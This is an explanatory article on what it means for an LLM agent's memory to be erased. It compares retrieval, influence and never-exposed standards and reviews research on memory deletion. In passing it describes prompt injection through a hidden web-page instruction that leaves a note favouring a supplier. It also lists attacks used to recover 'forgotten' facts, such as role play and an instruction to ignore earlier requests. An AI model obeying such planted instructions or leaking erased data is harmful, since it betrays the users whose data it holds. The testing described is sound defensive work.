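# Three standards for when an AI memory counts as erased

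## What an agent keeps from one message, and three meanings of "erased"

An AI agent is a large language model, a program trained to continue text, joined to software that lets it use tools, carry out tasks with many steps and keep notes from one conversation to the next. With these notes, a long-running assistant can list a user's past trips for a visa application, or plan a working week around a commute the user described months ago. But people may want some of the notes erased. A user may have told the assistant something confidential, or something that is no longer true. Someone may have pasted in a password by mistake. Or an attacker may have hidden an instruction in a web page that the agent read. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, consider this last case the common one, and in it the user never saw the instruction that has to be erased.

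People who ask for an erasure can mean at least three things. Some want to be sure that nobody can recover the record. Others want the agent to stop acting on what it read. The most demanding want the agent to be as it would have been if it had never received the record. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), treats suppressing an answer, deleting a record and stopping that record from shaping later actions as separate outcomes, each of which needs its own evidence. The places where an agent keeps information show why these outcomes are separate.

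### Where an agent keeps information

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory systems, divides a language model's memory into three kinds: weights, context window and external store.

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold whatever the model learned from its training text. A conversation does not change them. Ohrimenko (2026) points out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* that the software stores a user's messages separately and passes them to the model as text. A user's messages can still influence the weights of a later model. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered details from personal accounts to improve its models while a particular setting is on. Machine unlearning is the research field that studies how to remove data from weights.

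The context is the text that the model reads before it writes a reply: standing instructions, the conversation so far, some notes, and the newest message. The model has no other access to the user's past. Ohrimenko puts the maximum context length at 400,000 to a million tokens (word fragments) for recent models, and a lifelong assistant's history can exceed that. When it does, agent software replaces older turns with a summary or moves them to storage outside the model.

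That storage is the memory store, a database or folder where the agent keeps notes between sessions. A record is one item in the store, such as a single message, that has its own address and can be deleted. In OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents that run around the clock, the store is mostly plain text files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a profile file for stable preferences, a long-term file for lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file of notes for each day. The software loads the profile and the long-term file at the start of every session, but older daily notes enter the context only when a search finds them. A line in the profile is therefore in the model's context whatever the conversation is about.

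Much of a typical memory store is text that no user wrote. A derived memory is anything the agent wrote or computed from earlier records, such as a summary, an extracted fact, a profile note, or an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text and lets the software find passages on similar subjects.

The companies that run models also keep a cache. While a model reads its context, it computes intermediate values for every token, and the companies save these values so that a later request with the same opening text can skip the work. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its cache holds the computed numbers but not the text. On current models, an entry stays valid for at least 30 minutes by default, or at least 12 hours if the developer pays for it, and OpenAI may keep it longer. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, groups such caches with the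 weights, as memory that is harder to inspect and edit than an external store.

Other copies exist that nobody designed as memory. A database may leave the text of a deleted row in its free pages, an index can keep the embedding of a deleted note, and a backup made before the deletion still contains the note. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, read the code of mem0, an open-source memory layer, and found that the delete operation in version 2.2.1 writes the deleted memory's text into a history table. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

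In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat tool use as a channel alongside weights and memory, because an agent that can search the web or query a database can retrieve information its owner has just deleted from its store.

### How one message becomes several records

Ameur and colleagues describe a loop that memory layers share. When a message arrives, the software searches the store for related memories and gives them to a language model, along with the new message and a short window of recent messages. The model then writes new memories, which may be facts, corrections to older facts, or summaries of the session. The software computes an embedding for each and adds it to the index. Later searches bring these memories back into the context, where the model uses them to write more. After a few rounds, a memory can be several steps removed from anything the user typed.

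Systems differ in when they write to memory. OpenClaw's main consolidation job starts at three in the morning by default, according to OpenClaw's *Dreaming*. It reads recent notes and, where available, transcripts. It then scores candidate lines, partly by how often searches have turned them up, and merges those that qualify into the long-term file. Before merging, it saves the previous version of that file, which creates another copy. Anthropic's assistant Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. Since August 2026 it has added topics to memory during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

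Ohrimenko proposes a rule for tracing what came from a given message, using only a log of contexts. If message A was in the context when the model wrote B, then B depends on A. If B was in the context when the model wrote C, then C also depends on A, even if A had dropped out of the context by then. Ameur and colleagues define the corresponding set for stored memories, called the closure, as a record together with everything derived from it, directly or through other derived memories. Ohrimenko's rule is cautious and includes replies that may not have used A, because the log shows what was in the context but not what the model did with it.

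### Dana's thirty days

Take an invented user, Dana, whose assistant keeps this kind of memory and can read her email.

| Day | What happens | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Dana asks about notice periods | A message that hints at a plan |
| 8 | Dana asks about insurance between jobs | A second hint |
| 12 | Dana tells the assistant that she will quit her job in March | The message that states the plan |
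| 12, at night | The assistant writes a summary of the day | A derived memory that restates the plan |
| 15 | With the summary in its context, the assistant adds "prefers short commitments" to her profile | A derived memory that mentions no job |
| 20 | With the profile in its context, the assistant recommends a six-month lease, and Dana signs it | A reply in the transcript and a contract in the world |
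| Later | The landlord emails Dana about her move | A new record from outside |
| 30 | Dana deletes the day-12 message | |

The closure of the day-12 message contains the message itself, the summary, the profile note and the lease recommendation. It excludes the messages of days 5 and 8, which Dana wrote earlier and on her own. It also excludes the landlord's email, although the lease prompted it. The day-12 message influenced that email through Dana's signing of the lease, which happened outside the system, and the email then entered the system through her inbox. No log of contexts would reveal this connection.

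### The three standards and their first verdicts

Under the *retrieval standard*, a record counts as erased when a specified party using specified means can no longer recover it. If the party is Dana and her means are the app's message history and search box, the deletion succeeded, because the day-12 message is gone from both. The same deletion failed for an engineer at the provider who can open the day-29 backup, which still contains the message.

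Under the *influence standard*, a record counts as erased when its content no longer affects the agent's later states and outputs. Dana's deletion fails this standard because the summary still states her plan and the profile note still affects the assistant's advice. If she asks for a phone contract on day 31, the assistant reads "prefers short commitments" and is likely to suggest a monthly one. A search of the store for "quit" or "March" would find the summary but not the note.

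Widely used products also keep information after the conversation it came from is deleted. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it, and advises users to delete the memory, the original chat and every other source in which the information appears. Its "Don't mention this again" control reduces references to a detail but leaves the source in place, so it falls short of both standards. Claude's older memory dropped a deleted conversation from its summary within 24 hours. In the newer version, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, entries generated from a deleted conversation stay until the user deletes them one by one or resets the whole memory. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the general fault as a profile claim that remains active after the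 interaction it came from is gone.

Under the *never-exposed standard*, a record counts as erased when nobody can tell the agent apart from its never-exposed twin, an agent that never received the record but is otherwise the same. Yao and colleagues construct the twin by taking everything the agent observed, removing the record at the step where it came in, and rerunning the history. Dana's deletion also fails this standard. Her assistant's twin has no summary of the plan and no note about short commitments, and on day 20 it might have recommended a twelve-month lease. It is also unclear what email the twin should have from the landlord, who might have written something else, or nothing, if the lease had been different. Deleting the whole closure on day 30 would remove the summary and the note but leave the email in the inbox.

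### Erasing a record and erasing a fact

These verdicts concern one record, the day-12 message. Dana may have wanted the assistant to lose the fact that she is leaving her job, which is a larger request because several records can state or imply the same fact.

In Ohrimenko's example, a user tells a chatbot that they live in Paris and then asks questions whose answers depend on the city. If the user deletes the messages that mention Paris, a reader can still work out where they live from the later replies. Deleting the closure would remove those replies too, since the model wrote them with the first message in context. But it would not remove information that the user repeated independently. Ameur and colleagues note that if a user mentions a door code in two separate messages, forgetting one of them does not forget the code. They list this as one of three limits that no storage scheme can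 overcome. The other two are information already in the model's weights and anything that someone copied out of the system before the deletion request.

Dana's two early messages are a harder case than either of those. Neither message states the plan, but a person who read both would suspect it. The never-exposed twin received both, so it can guess that Dana is about to leave. If the assistant makes the same guess after the erasure, no more often and no more confidently than the twin, it meets the never-exposed standard for the day-12 message. Dana might still reasonably feel that it had forgotten nothing. To erase the fact itself, someone would have to decide which records imply it. That list has no clear limit, because a question about notice periods reveals little until it is read alongside a question about insurance between jobs.

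Erasing by record can also remove too much. The "forget" command described in OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* can select whole sessions but not a single fact about a person. When an entry draws on several sessions and the user selects one of them, the command removes the entire entry, because the software does not use a model to remove one session's contribution from the merged text. If Dana's night-time summary also mentioned a dentist's appointment, erasing the closure would also erase the appointment.

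Lin and colleagues define the target of erasure as a set of knowledge, wherever it is in the agent, while Ohrimenko's definition of deletion starts from a message. A result about one target does not carry over to the other, so anyone requesting erasure has to specify which they mean.

### Which parts, and who is checking

Applying any of the standards requires deciding which parts of the system it covers. Lin and colleagues measure whether information can be recovered, but only within a declared access boundary. Xu and colleagues also separate the parts within a request's scope that the operator can change and inspect from those it can't. If the latter belong to another company, that company's acknowledgement of the request does not establish that its copy is gone.

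Scope can change how the standards relate. Yao and colleagues argue that matching the twin makes the target inaccessible and removes its derived influence in a single step. That is right for the state they model, which includes the cache, working memory and unfinished plans but not backups. An agent could match its twin exactly while a backup still held the day-12 message word for word, and the engineer from the first verdict could read it there.

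The other choice is who checks and what access they have. Dana with a search box is a weak examiner. Ameur and colleagues assume a far stronger one, a thief who arrives after the erasure and obtains the system's current keys and all storage ever written, including backups. Access matters just as much for the other two standards. Someone who can open the profile file will see "prefers short commitments", but someone who can only question the assistant may miss it by never asking about a contract. The same questioner might be unable to tell Dana's assistant from its twin, even if comparing their files would reveal the difference in seconds.

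OpenClaw's documentation is unusually explicit about both choices. The command acts on one agent's memory at a time and does not change the original transcripts, untracked paraphrases, external backups or other agents' stores. A user can run a preview afterwards to look for leftovers, but according to the documentation, an empty preview is "not a certificate that no related information remains".

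## Judging whether a record can still be retrieved

Anyone applying the retrieval standard has to say who is trying to recover the record and how. The draft *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defines sanitising a disk or tape as making access to its data "infeasible for a given level of effort". For an agent's memory, four parties cover most cases.

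| Who is trying | Means | What is left to find after Dana's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its ordinary search of the memory store | The night-time summary, if the search ranks it high enough |
| Someone using the assistant | Any prompt, including indirect questions and tricks | The summary, and a guess from the messages of days 5 and 8 |
| An operator | Reading the store and the files behind it | Also the deleted message's embedding, if the database only hid it |
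| A thief | All storage ever written, backups included, and the current keys | Also the day-12 message itself, in the day-29 backup |

Each party can do everything the one above it can, and more. So if the thief can't retrieve an erased record, neither can the other three, at least from what the store contains. Dana's deletion fails against all four because the summary still restates her plan.

The first two rows are the easiest to test because the tester only has to ask questions, but a good result on them is also the easiest to misread.

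### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists met the same difficulty in people. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) called a memory available if it is still stored, and accessible if the person can recall it under the conditions of the test. They played recorded word lists to 929 high-school students, who heard a category name before each word or group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half the students then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, and the other half on answer sheets that listed the category names. On a list of 48 words from 48 categories, students given the category names recalled about 35 words, and students without them about 16.

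Both groups had heard the same list in the same way, and nobody had told them what the test would be like, so on average they had the same words in storage when it began. The students with blank lines had kept many words that they could not produce, and they produced more of them on a second test that gave them the category names. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that we cannot infer what a person's memory contains from what the person can recall.

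Mice explore new objects more than familiar ones. In *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, O'Leary, Bruckner and colleagues (2024) found that two weeks after seeing an object, mice explored it as much as a new one, as if they had forgotten it. When the researchers used light to activate the brain cells that had been active during learning, the preference for the new object came back. But some forgetting probably does destroy the memory. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* presents evidence that long-term forgetting in people comes from decay in storage. It also explains that the question is hard to settle because researchers infer forgetting only from a failed attempt to retrieve, and such a failure could have begun at any earlier stage.

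An agent's "I don't know" is similarly weak evidence that a record can no longer be retrieved. Its search may have missed the record, or the model may have read the record and declined to repeat it. But unlike a psychologist studying human memory, an operator can check the store directly.

### The highest recovery over every route

Lin and colleagues build this caution into a formal definition. Their benchmark, AUBench, covers agents that can answer from their weights, from a memory store or from a search tool. They define the recoverability of some target knowledge *f* from an agent *A* as

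$$\operatorname{Rec}_f(A) = \sup_{c \in C,\ \alpha \in \mathfrak{A}} \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_f}\left[ S_f(\tau_A(x; c, \alpha)) \right]$$

*x* is a question about the target, *c* is a route by which the agent may answer, and *α* is a permitted strategy for prompting the agent and using its tools. The trajectory *τ* is everything the agent did to reach its answer, including its searches and tool calls, and *S* scores how much of the target appears in it. The formula averages that score over the questions, then takes the highest average across all routes and strategies. An erasure succeeds if this number is at most a chosen threshold and the agent's usefulness on everything else has fallen by no more than a second threshold. Without the second condition, an agent that answered nothing would pass.

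Because the definition takes the highest value over all strategies, any single test gives only a lower bound. A high score proves that the erasure failed, but after a low score, another strategy might still recover the record.

Lin and colleagues tried to remove 5% of 4,000 questions about 200 fictitious authors from the weights of two models. They compared three methods, all of which retrain the weights to make the target answers less likely. These are the scores for one model, Qwen3-8B, on the target questions. Each score is the percentage of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Before any removal, the model scored 43.6.

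| Removal method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | With both | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 | 22.0 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 27.5 |

The definition requires judging a method by its highest score. KL minimisation is the worst by that measure, although it looks like the best on weights alone.

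The low scores with search are not successes. After gradient difference, the agent with search had mostly stopped working. It returned an empty answer to 58% of the target questions, and its score on the authors it was supposed to remember fell from 43.4 before any removal to 5.3.

The rise with memory is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute it to restored access to the target facts. But according to a note beside their overview diagram, the memory bank and the searchable documents had no record of the authors to be forgotten. If the note is right, part of the rise may come from better-phrased answers, because the score counts shared words, not facts. The table is therefore poor evidence that the memory store leaked anything, though it still shows that a test of the weights does not predict how the whole agent behaves.

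### Asking an agent to forget

Most people who want something erased will tell the assistant to forget it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. Its benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 synthetic dialogues, each spread over several sessions. In them, users reveal personal facts and later make a total of 135 requests to forget some of them. A request may cover one medical appointment, all financial information, everything from a certain month, or a conclusion the user never stated but that follows from other facts.

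Each dialogue also has a control version, in which small talk replaces the request. The control shows whether the system stored the personal facts in the first place. A system gets credit for forgetting only if it can answer a question in the control version and no longer answers it after the request. Because both versions contain the facts, the control doesn't show how a system that never saw them would behave.

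Xie and colleagues also ask about three facts per dialogue that nobody wanted erased, and check that the system can still learn a new fact of the same type. They then try to recover the erased fact by asking for it indirectly, through role play, with an instruction to ignore earlier requests, as a yes-or-no guess, and through related facts. A request passes end to end only if the system gets all of this right.

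They tested six memory systems with up to three language models each. The best combination, LangMem running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, passed two of 135 requests (1.5%), and most combinations passed none. The criterion is severe, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails every request in that dialogue. But the separate scores were low too, and no combination resisted more than 35.7% of the attacks.

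Most of the systems never passed the request to the store as an instruction to delete. The simplest one saves every message and cannot remove any, so it saved the request alongside the fact. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LightMem updates and merges only offline, which is too late for a request made during the dialogue. A-MEM can rewrite an old note when a related message arrives, but it cannot delete one. Mem0 can delete, but only if its extraction step finds that a new message calls for it, which seldom happened. LangMem's removal function is off by default, and even when Xie and colleagues switched it on, it could remove only notes that a search had just returned.

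These findings all concern requests made in conversation. Xie and colleagues deliberately never called a system's delete command themselves, so their results do not show what happens when a user presses a delete button.

Some systems seemed to forget because they had stopped answering. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the whole transcript in its context and no separate memory, it failed 81 of the questions about unrelated facts, and 66 of those failures were a blanket statement that it did not have the information. LangMem on GPT-5.6-Luna deleted facts nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. It kept only 20% of the unrelated facts by BEMULA's count, partly because it had never stored some of them. Both systems would score well on a test that checked only whether the target had disappeared.

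The attacks show the difference between the first two rows of the table of parties. When users asked to replace an old fact with a new one, every system on the two stronger models gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But no system withstood more than 30.5% of the attacks aimed at the old value, which was still stored word for word. The most effective attacks were often ordinary. For example, an indirect question got Mem0 on GPT-5.6-Luna to reveal the supposedly forgotten fact almost every time.

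### Working out a deleted fact from what remains

Even if an agent deletes the right message and everything it derived from it, the fact may still follow from other records. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 456 secrets into 15 fictional conversations averaging 2,893 messages each. For each secret, at least one message discloses it outright. About eight others, usually in different sessions, support it, but none of them reveals it alone.

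They then measured recovery in two ways. *Native recovery* is how often the assistant answers a question about the secret through its own search. *Residual recovery* is how often the same language model answers when given every surviving record that came from the disclosure or the supporting messages. This simulates an operator who knows exactly which records to read.

| Stage | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
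|---|---|---|
| Before any deletion | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| After deleting the disclosure and everything derived from it | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| After ten further guided deletions | 4–33% | 39–76% |

The ranges cover five memory designs and four language models. For the guided deletions, the software took the twenty messages its search ranked closest to the user's request, and a language model chose ten of them to delete, though no secret needed more than five deletions.

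To see what a deletion needs to achieve, call a combination of supporting messages a *sufficient set* if the secret follows from it, and a *minimal* sufficient set if the secret no longer follows once any one message is gone. A *cut* is a group of messages that includes at least one from every minimal sufficient set. If *D* is the set of messages that state the secret, then deleting a set *X* erases the secret when

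$$D \subseteq X \quad \text{and} \quad X \cap S \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every minimal sufficient set } S.$$

Suppose Dana's day-5 and day-8 questions together let a reader infer that she is about to leave her job, but neither does alone. The day-12 message and its summary must be deleted in any case, which leaves one minimal sufficient set, {day 5, day 8}. Deleting either of these two messages prevents the inference, so Dana can keep the one she finds more useful.

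Now suppose the landlord's email asks for payslips from April onwards. The request is routine on its own, but it reveals the plan when read with either of Dana's questions. There are now three minimal sufficient sets: {day 5, day 8}, {day 5, email} and {day 8, email}. The smallest cut has two members, because any single deletion leaves one set intact. If Dana deletes only the day-5 message, a reader can still work out the plan from the day-8 message and the email.

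Zhang and colleagues' secrets have almost 16 minimal sufficient sets each, and the smallest cut averages three messages. Cleanup fails mainly because the search does not return the messages that matter. In one case, the user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. The secret depends on a chain of four links: the hiring, the ownership, the marriage and the officer's identity. Two messages support each link, so there are 2⁴ = 16 minimal sufficient sets, and the smallest cut is both messages for any one link. These eight messages mention the right people and firms but share little of the request's wording, and the search ranked them from 3rd to 141st. Only two were in the top twenty, and they belonged to different links. The language model deleted both and used its other eight deletions on irrelevant messages, so every link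 still had at least one message supporting it.

Deleting more of the same twenty candidates would not have helped much. Across the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested this way, deleting all twenty lowered residual recovery by at most 6.5 percentage points compared with deleting ten. Choosing ten from sixty candidates instead lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points.

Cleanup also makes the assistant's own answers less informative about what can still be retrieved. In the system that stores messages word for word and searches them one by one, native recovery missed 5–9% of the recoverable secrets before any deletion and 76–82% after the guided cleanup. A cleanup that relies on search removes what the search can find, so what survives tends to be what it cannot find. A user who then asks "do you still know this?" will usually be told no, though in many cases a better search would find the information.

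Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to be supported by other messages, so their results do not show how often ordinary conversations contain such support. They also measured whether a fact could be recovered, which can happen even if a single record, such as the day-12 message, has been erased successfully.

### Reading deleted records from disk

An operator or a thief does not have to infer a deleted record's contents if the record is still on the disk. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examines databases that store embeddings for search. These databases commonly link each embedding to its nearest neighbours, and searches follow the links. Removing an entry would disturb the links, so the software usually marks it as deleted and skips it in results.

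The researchers put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into one such database, ChromaDB, and deleted 500. The database's normal interface no longer returned the deleted entries, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. They then used a model that turns embeddings back into text. From 98 deleted passages about living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. The reconstructions were loose paraphrases at best, and the method recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes. How much can be recovered depends on how well the model suits the text, so a better model could later recover more from the same stored embeddings. The method worked as well on a backup copy of the index as on the original.

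To test how much their thief could recover, Ameur and colleagues planted 35 invented secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations, had a small language model write the agent's memory, and then deleted the messages containing the secrets. The thief recovered all 35. The text of every deleted message was still in the database's free pages, which are marked as reusable but not wiped.

### Destroying the key

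Overwriting every copy of a record is often impractical, because nobody may know where all the copies are. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) describes how to use encryption to make a file on a backup tape unreadable without writing to the tape. The general idea is to encrypt each record under its own key before storing it, so that every later copy, in a backup or a free page, is also encrypted. To erase the record, the operator destroys the key, which leaves all the copies in place but unreadable.

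Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted embeddings and then discarded the key. Recovery of personal details fell to zero, and the operation took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. Better inversion models would not change the result, because the protection comes from the cipher and an encrypted vector has no meaning for them to recover.

The record is then unreadable only if the key is gone. If the software keeps its keys in an ordinary database and deletes one in the ordinary way, the key may survive in a free page, as Chakraborttii and colleagues warn. The final version of NIST's guidelines (2025) added advice on wiping keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages. Anyone who copied the key before it was deleted can still read the record.

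Destroying one record's key also does nothing to the memories the agent derived from it, since each has its own key. When Ameur and colleagues gave every record a separate key and destroyed the keys of the 35 messages, the free pages no longer helped the thief. But the thief still learned something about 22 of the secrets from the agent's own summaries and notes. The thief got the exact code or name for 14 of them and only the topic for the other eight. When a larger model wrote the memory, it copied details more faithfully, and the thief learned something about 67 of 71 secrets. Ameur and colleagues' own scheme destroys the keys for the whole closure.

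### What a retrieval test cannot detect

Suppose the provider properly wipes the keys to the day-12 message, the summary and Dana's two early questions. The profile note about short commitments remains, and the assistant still follows it when it gives Dana advice. But nobody can work out the plan from the note, so the erasure meets the retrieval standard against all four parties.

A hidden instruction in a web page can leave the same kind of residue. An agent that reads an instruction to favour one supplier may save only a note that the supplier is reliable. If the operator then erases the page's text, nobody can reconstruct the instruction from the note, but the agent may keep ordering from that supplier.

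The standard also doesn't count signs that an erasure took place. In Ameur and colleagues' scheme, a thief cannot read an erased record but can see that it existed, when the agent stored it, and how many memories came from it. Dana's never-exposed twin would have no such traces in its files.

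## Judging whether a record still influences the agent

To decide whether the note about short commitments in Dana's profile is left over from the deleted day-12 message, we have to know whether the profile would still contain the note if she had told the assistant something else that day.

This suggests a definition. Let *x* be the content of the record, and let *u* be everything else that reaches the agent from outside, such as other messages, emails and search results. Let *S*(*x*, *u*) be the agent's state after the erasure, together with everything it later writes and does. *S* is random, because a language model chooses its words partly by chance. The record has no remaining influence if

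$$S(x,u) \overset{d}{=} S(x',u) \quad \text{for all } x,\ x' \text{ and } u,$$

where the sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution. For Dana, imagine replacing "I will quit in March" with "I am staying for years" and running the thirty days again with every other input unchanged, including the deletion on day 30. If the note about short commitments then appears less often, the deleted message still influences the assistant.

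The definition compares two runs in which the record exists but says different things. A log line showing that some message arrived on day 12 would be the same in both runs, so it does not count as influence, although it would distinguish the assistant from its never-exposed twin.

### Editing a memory to see what changes

An experimenter can edit a memory store and let the agent continue from there, although nobody can rerun a month of a real user's life. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent 30 hours in a world of blocks and wrote what they learned in memory files. One goal was to build many towers. The world starts with enough blocks for two towers, and an agent can make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files. That agent's average fell from six towers to two, and its scores on three other goals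 did not change.

A drop like this could come from the disruption of editing rather than the lost content, so a good test needs a control, such as the one in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026). The experimenters copied each run when the software first replaced the agent's context, then gave the copies the agent's own notes, blank notes, or notes of similar length from a different task. Compared with the agent's own notes, blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and notes from the wrong task lowered it by 11.5. Having a file to read evidently helped little without the right content. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) applies a stricter test to robots. When the experimenters swapped in a memory of the opposite task history, the robot's behaviour shifted towards the target in that memory, even though it was the wrong target for the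 task.

These edits show how an agent's notes affect its behavior, but not which message the notes came from. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) varies the message itself, using two copies of an agent's memory. The researchers add a message containing an invented code to one copy, let the agent build a summary, and then delete the message. They repeat these steps on the other copy with a neutral message. When asked for the code once, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it in about two thirds of cases with the first copy and never with the second.

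The remaining third of the cases are not successful erasures. The summary in this benchmark is a verbatim copy of the old messages, and the model had all of it in its context, so it could read the code every time. In some tests the reply even contained the code, but the scoring program looked in the wrong field. A difference between the two copies therefore proves influence, but a tester may find no difference only because they asked the wrong question or misread the answer.

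### Paths inside the agent and paths through the world

Dana's message affected the day-30 assistant along two paths. One stayed inside the system, from the message to the summary to the profile note. The other left the system when Dana signed the six-month lease and came back as the landlord's email about her move.

The profile note counts as influence and the email does not, because the definition holds *u* fixed and the email is part of *u*. A stricter definition could let *u* change as the world responds. A different message on day 12 might then have led to a different lease and a different email, so the erasure would fail for as long as the landlord's email stayed in the inbox.

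The stricter version is hard to apply because no log records why the landlord wrote. It would also extend Dana's request to other people's messages. But the assistant can learn something about her plans from the email, and she may care about that more than about the profile note. A formal definition of deletion from outside the study of agents gives a principled way to decide how far the request should extend.

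### Deletion as control

Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, propose a definition called *deletion-as-control*. Under it, a company may use a person's data freely until that person asks for deletion. After that, the data may influence the company's state only through its earlier effects on other people.

Their definition compares two runs of the system that holds the data, which they call the controller.

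1. In the *real run*, the controller exchanges messages with Alice and with an environment that stands for everyone else. The run ends when Alice has asked for deletion and the controller has processed her request. It yields the controller's final state, its random choices *R*, and the messages the environment sent to it.
2. In the *ideal run*, the same controller starts again without Alice. It receives the environment's messages from the real run, word for word and in the same order, whatever it replies to them.

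The controller satisfies the definition if its real state has a plausible explanation that leaves Alice out. In detail, there must be a procedure that looks at the real run and picks random choices *R′* for the ideal run, such that

$$R' \approx_{\varepsilon,\delta} R \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\text{ideal state} = \text{real state}] \ge 1-\delta.$$

The first condition requires the picked choices to look like ordinary random ones. The probability of any event under *R′* must be at most e^ε times its probability under *R*, plus δ, and the same bound must hold with *R* and *R′* swapped. The procedure has to work for every Alice and every environment.

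Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a controller that stores a row of bits, initially random. Whenever a message arrives, the controller flips the stored bits at the positions where the message has a 1. Suppose it starts at 0110. Alice sends 1010, which changes the row to 1100, and then Bob sends 0001, which changes it to 1101. Alice asks for deletion and the controller does nothing. This still satisfies the definition, because a controller that had started at 1100 and heard only from Bob would also have ended at 1101, and 1100 was exactly as likely a start as 0110. A controller that kept a copy of its starting bits would fail, since anyone could compare the start with the end and work out what Alice sent.

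The example also shows why a definition of influence should compare probability distributions. If the starting bits are held fixed, changing Alice's message changes the final state. But whatever she sent, the final state is equally likely to be any row of bits, so it contains no information about her message.

Suppose Alice posts something on a public bulletin board, Bob copies it into his own post, and Alice then asks for deletion. The board must remove her post but may keep Bob's copy. His copy was a message from the environment, so the ideal run replays it, and Alice's words appear on the board in both runs. A stricter definition, *deletion-as-confidentiality*, requires that other people cannot tell whether Alice ever used the service, and no public board can satisfy it.

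The board must still remove every trace of Alice's own post from its internal storage. A board that only marks the post as deleted fails, because the ideal run would contain no such mark. A list kept in sorted order passes, because its layout depends only on its current contents.

The same construction works for one message if we put the day-12 message in Alice's role and treat all of Dana's other messages, along with the landlord's email, as the environment. The replay contains the email, so the assistant may keep it. The replay does not contain the day-12 message, so the assistant must delete the summary and the profile note, unless it would plausibly have written the same note anyway. This is slightly stronger than the influence standard because the ideal run leaves the message out, so even a log line showing that it once arrived would count as a failure.

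Cohen and colleagues considered restricting only what the controller does after the deletion, but decided to restrict its stored state because a controller that behaved well but kept the data could publish it at any time. The same applies to agents. An assistant that happens not to mention short commitments during a week of testing can still mention them on the eighth day if the note is in its profile.

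### When doing nothing is enough

Some systems can satisfy deletion-as-control without acting on a deletion request. A training method is *differentially private* if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any resulting model by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A company can train a model this way, discard the training data, and publish the model. If Alice later asks the company to delete her data, it can ignore the request, because the same model would have been almost as likely without her data.

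Cohen and colleagues allow an operator to do nothing and claim success when a person had almost no effect on the result, because there is then almost nothing to remove. They reject an objection by Thudi and colleagues (2022), who argue that a definition allowing this is not well defined. But they accept two limits on using differential privacy in this way. First, the guarantee is for individuals and weakens as more people ask for erasure. With ε = 0.1, one person's data changes probabilities by a factor of at most about 1.1, but for a hundred people together the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Second, they say differential privacy should not protect a company that collected its data without proper consent, since a regulator may want every benefit of that data removed.

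An assistant's memory can rarely use differential privacy. The memory is meant to let a single message from Dana change the advice she gets, and differential privacy would prevent that. Removing a record's influence from an agent therefore requires tracing what the record affected.

### What a log of contexts can guarantee

Testing every stored item by experiment would be slow and could still miss some influence. The alternative is to assume influence wherever it was possible and erase the record's whole closure. To compute the closure, the software must know each derived memory's parents. Ameur and colleagues use what they call the sound rule, which counts as parents all the items that were in the model's context when it wrote the memory. Applying the rule requires a log of what was in the context, but no knowledge of how the model works.

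Deleting the closure of a record *s* is provably enough to remove the influence of what *s* said, under certain assumptions. If we treat the model as a function that produces a new memory from its context, its weights and some random choices, then nothing outside the closure depends on what *s* said.

The proof takes the memories in the order the agent wrote them. The first derived memory outside the closure cannot have had *s* in its context, or it would be in the closure. The model therefore wrote it from only other messages, its weights and randomness. The context of the next memory outside the closure can contain only other messages and earlier memories that don't depend on *s*, so that memory doesn't depend on *s* either. The same reasoning applies to every later memory outside the closure.

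Ameur and colleagues also assume that incoming messages are statistically independent of one another. Dana's messages are not, because the day-12 message partly caused the landlord's email. Part of the result still holds, since nothing outside the closure depends any further on the day-12 message once the email is taken as it arrived. Deletion-as-control also takes the email as it arrived, so the closure and the replayed messages set the same limit on what counts as the day-12 message's influence.

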